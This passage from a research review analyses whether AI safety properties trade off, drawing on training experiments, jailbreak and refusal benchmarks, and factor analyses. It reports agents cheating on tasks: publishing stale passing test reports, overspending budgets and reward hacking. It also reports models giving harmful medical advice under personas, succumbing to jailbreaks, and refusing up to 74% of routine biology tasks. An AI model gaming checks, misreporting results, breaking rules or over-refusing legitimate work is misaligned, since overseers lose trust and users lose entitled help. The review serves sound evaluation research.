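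Broad training worked better than narrow training, but even the least successful narrow training cut harmful answers on HarmBench by about 56 percentage points. The narrowly trained models improved substantially on categories left out of their training, even though the team had removed harassment examples that also concerned weapons. But HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a general habit of refusing could produce much of this improvement.

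In the experiment, another model had revised the safety answers according to one of four sets of principles. Three were based on ethical theories, and the fourth told the assistant to defer to humans. Among the broadly trained models, the one trained to defer to humans was the least safe. Perhaps an assistant that has learned mainly to defer has less reason to refuse harmful requests.

### Selective persistence

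Jagadeesh and colleagues next tested whether the good conduct persisted under pressure. They began conversations with a prompt telling the model to adopt one of three personas: one that gave inaccurate and misleading medical guidance, one that gave prohibited responses about mental health, or one that gave careful medical guidance. The table shows average scores on five health and mental-health evaluations.

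| Persona | Baseline | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Prohibited mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical persona lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 but the trained model's by only 0.119. The careful persona raised both scores by about 0.09. The trained model became harder to steer towards harm but stayed as easy to steer towards helpful behaviour, which OpenAI calls selective persistence.

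This result suggests that a model's obedience doesn't have to fall as its safety improves. If the model had a single tendency to obey, training it to resist harmful instructions should also have made it resist helpful ones. Instead, it seems to have responded to what each instruction would lead it to do. In training on instruction conflicts, by contrast, an instruction's rank decides whether the model follows it.

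However, the careful persona is an easy test of obedience because the training rewarded the same kind of behaviour. An instruction unrelated to safety would be a better test. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, the trained model scored 0.176 and the baseline 0.164, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −3.5 to +5.9 percentage points. A small loss in instruction following is therefore possible, but a loss as large as the 8 to 16 points that Han and colleagues found after consistency training is unlikely.

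In the same tests, the trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on a software engineering benchmark, a surprisingly large gain from replacing 5% of the data with conversations about good conduct. Learning not to cheat may have improved its coding habits. The gain could also come from chance differences between training runs, which the error bars don't include. If so, some of the safety gains are less certain too.

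The pressures were also milder than a determined attack. The personas concerned only health, none disguised a request for hazardous content, and no attacker adapted them to the trained model. Resistance varied between evaluations. On one version of HealthBench, a test graded against criteria written by doctors, the bad medical persona still lowered the trained model's score by 0.26, compared with 0.34 for the baseline.

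### Training the model to give bad advice

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. This kind of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Model trained on the traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
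| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following the Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the bad conduct spread much less in the model trained on the traits.

The comparison doesn't show that the traits were responsible, because the other model had received no reinforcement learning, and any large amount of it might have had the same effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet separated the effect of trait training from that of standard post-training. An obvious next test would be to fine-tune the compute-matched baseline on the same bad advice. The persona experiment avoids this problem because it used that baseline.

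Better behaviour by default doesn't guarantee this kind of resistance. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), changes to the pre-training data made models less misaligned at first, but all four models in the study still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad examples.

### From one agent task to another

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, studied whether a model keeps to stated rules while doing a job, which is a narrower kind of good conduct. Shen trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on tasks where breaking a rule could earn more reward than any strategy that followed the rules. In one task, the agent had to repair software and publish test results, but could publish an outdated report that showed a pass. In another, it had to allocate resources over several periods, but could spend more than its authorised total.

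One copy trained on the software task for the task reward alone. A second copy trained on the same task with a penalty for breaking the rules:

reward = task reward − λI.

Here I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and λ, the size of the penalty, was 1. Following the rules becomes the best strategy once λ exceeds the extra reward available from breaking them. The agent saw no examples of how to comply and had to find a way by trial and error.

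On the software task, the first copy broke a rule in all 48 attempts and the second in none. Shen then tested both on new versions of the resource task, which neither had seen in training. A violation counts as profitable if it earned more than any strategy that followed the rules could.

| Result on the resource task | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
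| Any violation | 62.9% | 74.2% | 62.9% |
| Work done with a larger authorised budget | 0.632 | 0.572 | 0.646 |

Compared with training on task reward alone, adding a safety penalty on one task reduced profitable violations on the other from 45.2% to 27.4%. Most of that difference arose because training on task reward alone had made the model worse than it was at the start. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained with the penalty committed only three fewer profitable violations in 62 attempts, and the total number of violations was the same.

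Transfer was larger when Shen trained another pair of agents on two resource tasks and tested them on preparing releases, where the rules about evidence and approval changed partway through. The untrained model completed 67.2% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% after training for task reward alone and 89.1% after training with the penalty. How much training transfers seems to depend heavily on which tasks a developer trains and tests on.

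Extra caution doesn't explain these gains. All the agents did the full work on the release tasks, and on the resource task the penalised agent did slightly more work than the untrained model when it had permission to use more resources. However, the instructions stated every rule the agents had to follow, so these results, like those from training on the instruction hierarchy, don't cover hazardous requests that no rule mentions.

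## The same models on different safety tests

Most published safety results come from testing finished models side by side. These results are evidence about whether safety properties occur together, not whether training a model on one changes another. However, they cover the models people use most, while many of the training experiments used small open models.

### Two companies test each other's models

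In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) published its results in August as *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. The report covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without reasoning first. Newer models have since replaced all six, but the results show how an apparent trade-off shrank when people read the answers.

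Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did best on conflicts between system and user messages, slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the other models. In this test, the system message sets a rule and the user spends several turns trying to get the model to break it. But both Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini on jailbreaks. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that Anthropic had weakened Claude's jailbreak resistance by making it more obedient to system messages.

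The conflict test probably favoured Claude. Human testers had found the conversations by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed the same user messages to the other models. A message that exploits one model's weaknesses won't necessarily work on another, and a replayed message may not fit the new model's last reply. OpenAI expected Claude to do well for this reason and warns that Claude may have other weaknesses that the test doesn't cover.

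The test also counted some good behaviour as failure. In one conversation, the system message told the model to speak only in poems, and the user described a friend who seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave direct advice. OpenAI regards this as the right response, but the test gave full marks only for replies in verse.

### A gap that came mostly from the grader

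One of the jailbreak tests was StrongREJECT v2. OpenAI chose 60 questions in areas its policies prohibit and put each through about 20 variations, such as translating it or adding distracting instructions. That makes roughly 1,200 attempts per model. An automatic grader scored how bad each answer was, and OpenAI reported a measure called Goodness@0.1:

Goodness@0.1 = average of (1 − badness) over the most harmful tenth of the attempts.

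Suppose a model gives 1,140 completely safe answers and 60 completely harmful ones. Its average score is 0.95. If Goodness@0.1 averages the worst tenth of all 1,200 attempts, those 120 include all 60 failures, and the score is 0.5. Scoring the worst answers is a sensible way to measure security because attackers will use whatever works best.

Goodness@0.1 also magnifies grading errors. If the grader wrongly gives 12 safe answers the maximum badness score, the ordinary average falls by 0.01. But all 12 land in the worst tenth, so Goodness@0.1 can fall by as much as 0.1.

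OpenAI reviewed a large selection of the apparent failures by hand and concluded that grading errors caused most of the small gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's two reasoning models. These errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, because the grader often marked answers as failures when they declined or redirected a request without bluntly refusing it.

In one example, a landlord who disliked old people, disabled people and families with babies asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of the real reason for turning them away. Sonnet 4 refused to help with discrimination and passed. Opus 4 told the landlord to apply the same lawful criteria to every applicant, and the grader marked this as a successful jailbreak. Opus 4's answer gives no help with discrimination and resembles the redirection that safe-completion training rewards. With this grader, training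 a model to redirect users could make it appear less resistant to jailbreaks.

After the review, OpenAI judged Claude to be about level with o3 on this test. It based this judgement on reading answers rather than on new scores, but it had no obvious reason to favour a competitor. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two models without reasoning, were still clearly easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models.

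The models also had different weaknesses. Claude was most vulnerable to harmful requests framed as questions about history, which o3 resisted better. Most of o3's failures involved encoded requests, and a few involved less common languages or combined attacks. A developer could therefore change which model scores higher by changing the mix of attacks in the test.

Claude sometimes resisted jailbreaks in languages with little training data, such as Guarani, apparently only because it didn't understand the requests. Teaching it more Guarani could lower its jailbreak score without weakening its refusals. Comparing the model before and after that training would make this look like a trade-off between capability and safety.

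### The tutor test

Another of OpenAI's tests measures jailbreak resistance and adherence to the instruction hierarchy together. The system message tells the model to act as a math tutor who guides students without giving them the answer, and the user tries to get the answer by ordinary persuasion.

The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did very well. So did Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. But Sonnet 4 had failed somewhat more often than Opus 4 on the earlier conflict test, which also measures whether a user can override a system message. The reasoning settings may explain part of this reversal. But if two tests of the same property can rank models this differently, different rankings on tests of two properties are weak evidence that the properties conflict.

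The best models failed in different ways. Sonnet 4 was better than o3 at resisting appeals to outside authority or sympathy, such as an order from a programme director or a student's urgent exam. o3 was better at resisting claims that the tutoring rules had changed during the conversation, which it treated as ordinary user messages that ranked below the system message. The most effective message, which worked on all but one of the models, was just a calm claim to be a fellow tutor evaluating the teaching.

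Deployment settings also affected the scores. When OpenAI also put the rules in a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left these results out of the main comparison because Claude had no equivalent message. That made the comparison more even, but it left out a protection that businesses can use with OpenAI's models.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's half of the exchange, o3 behaved most robustly in simulated scenarios, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. So o4-mini, which was among the strongest models in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, was among the weaker ones in Anthropic's misuse tests.

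A general tendency to refuse doesn't explain the results either. On difficult factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, far more often than o3 and o4-mini, yet they didn't have the best jailbreak scores. Declining because an answer might be wrong and declining because it might be harmful seem to be at least partly separate.

### Chemical and biological safeguards in late 2026

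Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs separate jailbreak tests for chemical and biological weapons and has results for 54 models on each. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. The table shows results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* for three models released in November 2026. The first two columns show the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. The reward hacking column shows the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

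| Model | Chemical | Biological | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The chemical and biological rates rise together, with a correlation of 0.996, but this comes from only three models, two of which OpenAI released on the same day. Even if the two tests were unrelated, three models would fall in the same order on both one time in six.

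The chemical and biological rates could still plausibly move together in a larger set of models, because a jailbreak that defeats a model's refusals in general will work on both subjects, and a company is likely to build its filters for both at once. But the rates aren't interchangeable. Gemini 4 Neon's chemical rate is four times GPT-6.2 Astra's, while its biological rate is only about double.

The models rank in the same order on reward hacking, with a tenfold gap between Astra and Neon, although reward hacking has no obvious connection to refusing weapons requests. One possible explanation is that models have a broad disposition to behave well, as in the experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues. Another is that OpenAI worked harder on both problems. Models from one company can also differ widely. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released six days before Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs.

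Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models. In the late November 2026 competition, all 24 models resisted most attempts. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, so current models still differ widely in security.

None of these figures measures how often models refuse ordinary users' legitimate requests, and in biology such refusals are common. LatchBio built its refusal benchmark from 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. The 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Many refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. In signal detection terms, a system that refuses both equally often has a d′ of zero, however often it refuses.

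Better separation of hazardous tasks from routine ones seems possible. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that the company's Grok 4.6 was the best model LatchBio had tested at refusing hazardous tasks while completing routine ones. This is the developer's own summary of an outside test, and the best model in a weak group may still be unreliable.

### Combining refusals and harmless answers in one score

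Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also counts over-refusal against a model in its Safety Index. *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the index as a score built from five evaluations. Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The company developed the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse when faced with common adversarial techniques.

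The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Both sets of requests cover the same types of harm. Refusals get more weight because the harms are severe.

Take two invented models, and suppose that refusals count twice as much as harmless answers:

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
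| Cautious | 99% | 70% | (2 × 99 + 70) / 3 = 89.3 |
| Permissive | 90% | 88% | (2 × 90 + 88) / 3 = 89.3 |

The scores are identical, but the permissive model gives ten times as many harmful answers, and the cautious one turns away two and a half times as many legitimate users. The cautious model also separates harmful from legitimate requests better, with a d′ of about 2.9 compared with 2.5. Buyers running a chemistry course or worried about terrorism should look at the two rates rather than the index. Averaging plain and adversarial tests can also hide a difference, because strong refusals of plain requests can offset weak resistance to jailbreaks.

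The index covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, but by design it starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes grading easier because testers can agree on what a model should refuse, but it leaves out much of the dual-use science that models have the most trouble with. A model could do well on the index and still refuse to help a vaccine researcher, or give an attacker a useful detail when asked an innocent-sounding question.

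Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that check requests or answers. A motivated attacker would face the same conditions, so this is a reasonable way to measure risk. But the index is a poor guide to the effects of training, because part of a closed model's advantage may come from a filter.

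### Risk and over-refusal on paired prompts

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) had already shown why both rates matter. It tested 26 models on 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. In one pair, the adversarial prompt asks for a retelling of a famous 1950 robbery in which the thieves defeat modern security systems, and the harmless prompt asks only for an account of the robbery.

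For each adversarial prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain. A panel of language models used these questions to grade the answers. This avoids the problem with the landlord example, because the panel checks for useful harmful content instead of the wording of a refusal. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal |
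|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Among these four, each model with a lower risk score has a higher over-refusal score, which looks like a trade-off, but its size varies widely. o1's risk score was 44.6 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and its over-refusal score was only 3.8 points higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk score was 7.6 points lower than o1's, and its over-refusal score was 16.6 points higher. Knowing one score therefore doesn't help much in estimating how large the other is. Knight and colleagues picked these four models to illustrate different balances, so the ordering may not hold for all 26.

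Successive models from one company can show the same kind of trade-off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer harmless prompts than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a much higher risk score. Anthropic may have chosen a looser threshold for refusing, or the two changes may have had separate causes.

Knight and colleagues took more care than most to keep the comparison fair. Their experts developed the prompts by attacking models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about equally often, and developed a further fifth of the prompts against other companies' models. This reduces the bias that probably affected OpenAI's conflict test. Only 37 of the adversarial prompts concern chemical weapons and 30 concern biological weapons, so the overall scores mostly reflect other dangers.

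### Uneven profiles

A model can do well on standard safety tests but badly under attack, even worse than a model that did poorly on the standard tests. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro ...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a January comparison of models that newer ones have mostly overtaken. The table gives their scores for text, where higher is safer. The compliance tests check answers against regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act.

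| Model | Standard benchmarks | Under attack | 18 languages | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.59% | 54.26% | 77.50% | 90.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.06% | 41.17% | 67.00% | 73.54% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.09% | 31.43% | 51.75% | 64.58% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.19% | 33.42% | 64.00% | 77.11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.60% | 46.39% | 45.97% | 45.97% |

GPT-5.2 ranked first in every column, while the other models' rankings varied. Qwen3-VL was second on compliance but fourth under attack, and Grok 4.1 Fast was last on standard benchmarks but second under attack. Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or nearly last on every dimension, which their own figures contradict.

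The rank correlation between the benchmark and attack columns is 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Without Grok, it rises to 0.8. With so few models, one unusual model can determine whether two properties seem closely related or almost unrelated. Studies of dozens of models are better suited to measuring the relationship.

One of the figures is probably a copying error, though it doesn't affect the comparison between benchmarks and attacks. Grok has exactly the same score for languages and compliance, and Ma and colleagues rank Doubao fifth on languages even though its score there is higher than Grok's.

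The kind of attack matters even more than the choice of model. In tests that combined text with images, GPT-5.2 scored 97.24% under attack, higher than its 92.14% on standard benchmarks for images and text. It scored 54.26% under text attacks. The text tests probably used stronger attacks, which would mean that an "adversarial robustness" score mainly measures how one model fared against one set of attacks.

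The split can be far wider on weapons and cyberattacks. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under jailbreak attacks.

### What comparisons cannot show about cause

The contrast from August 2025 had at least four possible explanations. Training Claude to rank instructions could have weakened its jailbreak resistance. Anthropic could have put more work into handling conflicting instructions than into resisting jailbreaks. The conflict test could have favoured Claude because testers had built it by attacking OpenAI's models. The jailbreak grader could have penalised the way Claude declined requests. Each of these would produce the same pattern of scores. OpenAI's manual review gave good evidence for the grader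 explanation, but reading answers could not show whether the training had also contributed.

Zheng and colleagues trained the same open models with and without such conflicts and found positive transfer, whereas the comparison between companies weakly suggested a trade-off. Their experiment is much better evidence about what training does, although they used smaller models and put a safety policy in the system message.

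Ma and colleagues' explanations for each model's profile go further than their comparison allows. They attribute Qwen3-VL's high compliance and low attack scores to a "rule-centric alignment strategy", and Doubao's weakness under attack to safety that remains secondary to helpfulness. Both explanations are plausible, and the one for Doubao resembles the competing-objectives hypothesis. But the team tested the models from outside, which can't show how training produced these results. Qwen3-VL may have been trained on examples that resembled the compliance questions, or Doubao's developer may have spent less time defending against jailbreaks.

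Changing one setting on a single model gives clearer evidence. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off than with it on. The parameters stayed the same, so training can't explain the difference. The result shows that reasoning before an answer doesn't always help, but not how training a model to reason affects its refusals.

Comparisons can still rule out some sweeping claims. GPT-5.2 led on all four of Ma and colleagues' text measures, so doing well on one of them doesn't force a model to do badly on the others. This doesn't show that safety has no drawbacks, because none of the four scores isolates over-refusal.

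As with *RefusalBench*, outsiders can test closed models only as whole services, including their filters. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* acknowledges that its refusal benchmark could not separate the effect of classifiers from that of other safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a policy report from the research organisation GovAI, makes the broader point that there is no agreed way to judge such safeguards or compare them across models and deployments.

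The safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, repeatedly gives models the same 542 expert-written prompts, ranging from the most dangerous topics to harmless biology, and scores refusals of hazardous prompts separately from answers to benign ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most scores stayed flat, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57% in early November. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* treats such changes as evidence that developers are adjusting the safeguards around their models. A researcher who tested the Anthropic model in October would have found much more over-refusal than one who tested it a month later, and could easily have attributed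 this to the model's training.

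## Whether one trait explains safety scores across many models

In 2026, several teams compared safety scores across groups ranging from a dozen to nearly 200 models. Some teams used methods from educational testing to estimate how many traits explain the scores. If one trait explained most of the scores, a developer could measure one safety property and infer the others.

### Models as test-takers

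Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing. It assumes that each test-taker has an ability that nobody can observe directly, and estimates it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In safety research, the test-takers are models and the test items are prompts. The "right" answer is whatever the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one. The usual formula is

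P = σ(a(θ − b)).

P is the probability that the model gives the rewarded answer, θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. The larger a is, the more sharply the probability rises as θ passes b.

Take two invented harmful prompts, both with a difficulty of 1, and two invented models:

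| | Model with θ = 0 refuses | Model with θ = 2 refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a = 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| Prompt with a = 2 | 12% | 88% |

The second model is about 1.6 times as likely as the first to refuse the first prompt, but more than seven times as likely to refuse the second. Refusing the second prompt is therefore much better evidence of a high θ, though a simple pass rate would count the two refusals equally.

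The formula also shows why easy prompts reveal little. The information a prompt provides about a model is a²P(1 − P). For the second prompt, this is 1 when θ is 1 but only about 0.01 when θ is 4, because a model that strict would almost certainly refuse.

Once each model has an ability score for each benchmark, the researcher can use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could produce the correlations between benchmarks. A benchmark's loading on a factor is the strength and direction of the link between them. With one factor, the predicted correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72, and loadings of 0.9 and −0.8 give −0.72. If the actual correlations are far from the predictions, the researcher adds another factor. The researcher also has to name each factor by judging what the benchmarks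 that load on it have in common.

### Strictness comes first

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected 192 models' answers to 5,255 prompts from eight benchmarks. Their factor analysis used the 134 models that had a valid score on every prompt they kept.

One factor explained 47% of the variation in ability and fitted badly. Its error on a standard measure of misfit was 0.32, where a close fit is below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The team named the three factors as follows:

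| Factor | Benchmarks | Grading method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Adversarial Humanities Benchmark and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity score for the first, a classifier for the second |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlated with those two at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests therefore tended to refuse more of these harmless ones too. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark also loaded on strictness. It tests whether models stay safe when a request's style changes, and is the closest benchmark in the set to a jailbreak test.

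Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident of at least two factors but less sure of the third. One version of their test for the number of factors indicated three, and another indicated two. When they fitted a one-trait model directly to the individual answers, the trait was again strictness, with loadings of 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. So the single trait that best summarises these benchmarks is one a developer wouldn't want to maximise.

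The negative correlation doesn't mean that a model can't do well on both kinds of request. Suppose a model's score on harmful requests is D + S and its score on harmless ones is D − S. Here D is discernment (half of d′) and S is strictness (the refusal threshold c with its sign reversed). Across a set of models, the covariance of the two scores is

variance of D − variance of S.

The covariance is negative whenever models differ more in strictness than in discernment. If D and S are unrelated, a correlation of −0.7 means that the variance of S is nearly six times the variance of D. This estimate is rough, since the benchmarks use different requests and graders make mistakes, but it is consistent with some models judging requests better than others. Developers seem to have chosen very different thresholds, and that variation hides most of the differences in judgement.

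### One dimension across types of harm

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They analysed 1.9 million responses from 61 model configurations to 315 prompts in ten languages, covering 18 types of harm. The first factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the second, above the minimum ratio of 3 they required to treat the data as one-dimensional. They concluded that models that refuse one type of harmful request generally refuse the others. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline.

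The apparent conflict probably arises because this study had no separate set of harmless requests. If every score is D + S (discernment plus strictness), a model can score well by judging requests accurately or by refusing nearly all of them, and the analysis can't distinguish between these. The single dimension could therefore be discernment, strictness or a mixture of the two.

Zhang and colleagues have published the study's data, which other teams could use to help settle whether strictness or discernment explains the main dimension. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using the user's credit card details. Models that refuse more of the harmful prompts should also refuse more of these 45 if strictness explains the dimension, and fewer if discernment does.

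The 61 configurations came from only 16 models, each run at up to four settings that control how random its answers are, so the sample was also less varied than its size suggests. Grok configurations gave unsafe answers up to 28.1% of the time, while none from the other four families exceeded 11.8%. That gap could produce a large first factor even if the other models differed from one another in several ways.

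A single dimension also doesn't imply that models are equally safe across all types of harm. Averaged over all configurations, models responded safely to 97.8% of prompts asking for personal information but only 89.0% of those about weapons. A model could have the same rank in both categories and still be much less safe on weapons.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, 16 of them Grok, whereas a simple version of mismatched generalisation would predict that models always do worse in languages with less training data. The team checked whether Grok had failed to understand the other languages and found that such failures changed its unsafe rates by less than one percentage point.

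The lack of harmless requests can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, because five of the benchmarks Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used test refusal of harmful requests, and these are spread over all three factors. Zhang and colleagues found one main factor across 18 types of harm, but they used the same grader for every answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used each benchmark's own grader, so some of their factors may reflect how the benchmarks are graded.

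### Tests that share a label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which gave usable rankings. They applied two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same concept should rank models similarly (convergence), and tests of different concepts should rank them less similarly (discrimination).

Models' scores on different tests of the same capability, such as reasoning, were generally correlated, but their scores on safety tests often were not. Pairs of tests meant to measure the same property, whether refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, often had correlations near or below zero. A word like "safety" may cover several different properties, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made.

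They also used item response theory to compare pairs of tests. For each pair, they fitted one version with a single ability shared by both tests and another with a separate ability for each test. They then compared how well each predicted held-out answers, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities improved AUC by an average of 0.012 for pairs of capability tests with the same label and 0.032 for pairs of safety tests with the same label. The largest improvement for any combination of labels was 0.062, for refusal tests paired with over-refusal tests.

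A single strictness trait would explain that last result just as well as separate traits for refusal and over-refusal. The shared-ability version assumes that a higher ability raises both scores, so it can't represent a trait that raises one and lowers the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests to avoid this problem, but they don't mention doing the same for over-refusal.

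Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with their capability rankings than with their rankings on other tests in the same safety group. The unsafe-behaviour group includes WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. A model that learns more biology will probably answer more questions correctly and so be rated less safe, even if it refuses every request for help with a weapon.

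### Does grading create the third factor?

Grading format also affected how strongly tests correlated with each other. Desai and colleagues examined what predicted a high correlation between any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests. Sharing a format (multiple choice, free answers matched to a reference, or free answers graded by a language model) had a coefficient of 0.275, compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. When the team distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

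This overstates the case for format. In that comparison, every test graded by a language model was a refusal test, and only one refusal test used another format, so the effect of format is almost impossible to separate from the effect of testing refusal. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test from SGBench, produced rankings more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of the other refusal tests. Picking the safe option in an exam seems to be a different skill from refusing a user's request.

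Grading could also explain the contextual harm factor. Its only two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two of the eight graded by string matching, which looks for set phrases such as an apology. AdvBench tests refusal of harmful requests, so by subject it belongs with HarmBench. A random split of the eight benchmarks into one group of four and two pairs would pair these two one time in 14, so their pairing is weak evidence that grading explains the factor.

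The other two factors follow the same pattern. Language models graded all four benchmarks on the strictness factor, while simpler automatic scorers graded the two on the truthfulness factor. One of those two, Do-Not-Answer, is another test of refusing harmful requests, and it's not obvious why it should measure truthfulness.

String matching can change results a great deal, as it did in the jailbreak tests by Nguyen and colleagues. A model that declines politely without a stock phrase would lose points on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC, so the two would correlate even if they measured different kinds of judgement. To check whether this happened, researchers could regrade the existing AdvBench answers with a language model and repeat the factor analysis. If AdvBench moved to the strictness factor, the third factor would mostly be a product of grading. The strictness factor is more secure, because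 its main evidence is an opposition between tests that all use language models as graders.

### Agents: hardly any agreement

Tests of agents agreed even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four benchmarks rank 12 models. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, and ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a performance target. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 (p = 0.94), where 1 means the rankings are identical. Four random rankings would average about 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

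Two of the four rankings are doubtful. Ten of the 11 models with complete results had an attack success rate of zero on InjecAgent, so the benchmark hardly ranked them.

The AgentDojo scores may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated attack success as one minus a "security" score. By that measure, every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Grok 4.20, by far the worst model on AgentHarm, was the safest. If the security score is already the rate of successful attacks, the subtraction reverses the ranking. Recalculating W from the published rounded scores gives about 0.15 as they stand and about 0.45 with AgentDojo reversed. Li and colleagues believe the failures are real because the models ranked similarly in most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but reversed scores would produce equally similar rankings. Until someone checks the direction of the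 security score, this study is weak evidence that the properties are unrelated.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models and reported a median correlation between benchmarks of only 0.22. That figure appears to include two knowledge exams. These are the correlations between the three safety tests that most models completed:

| Pair | Rank correlation | Models |
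|---|---|---|
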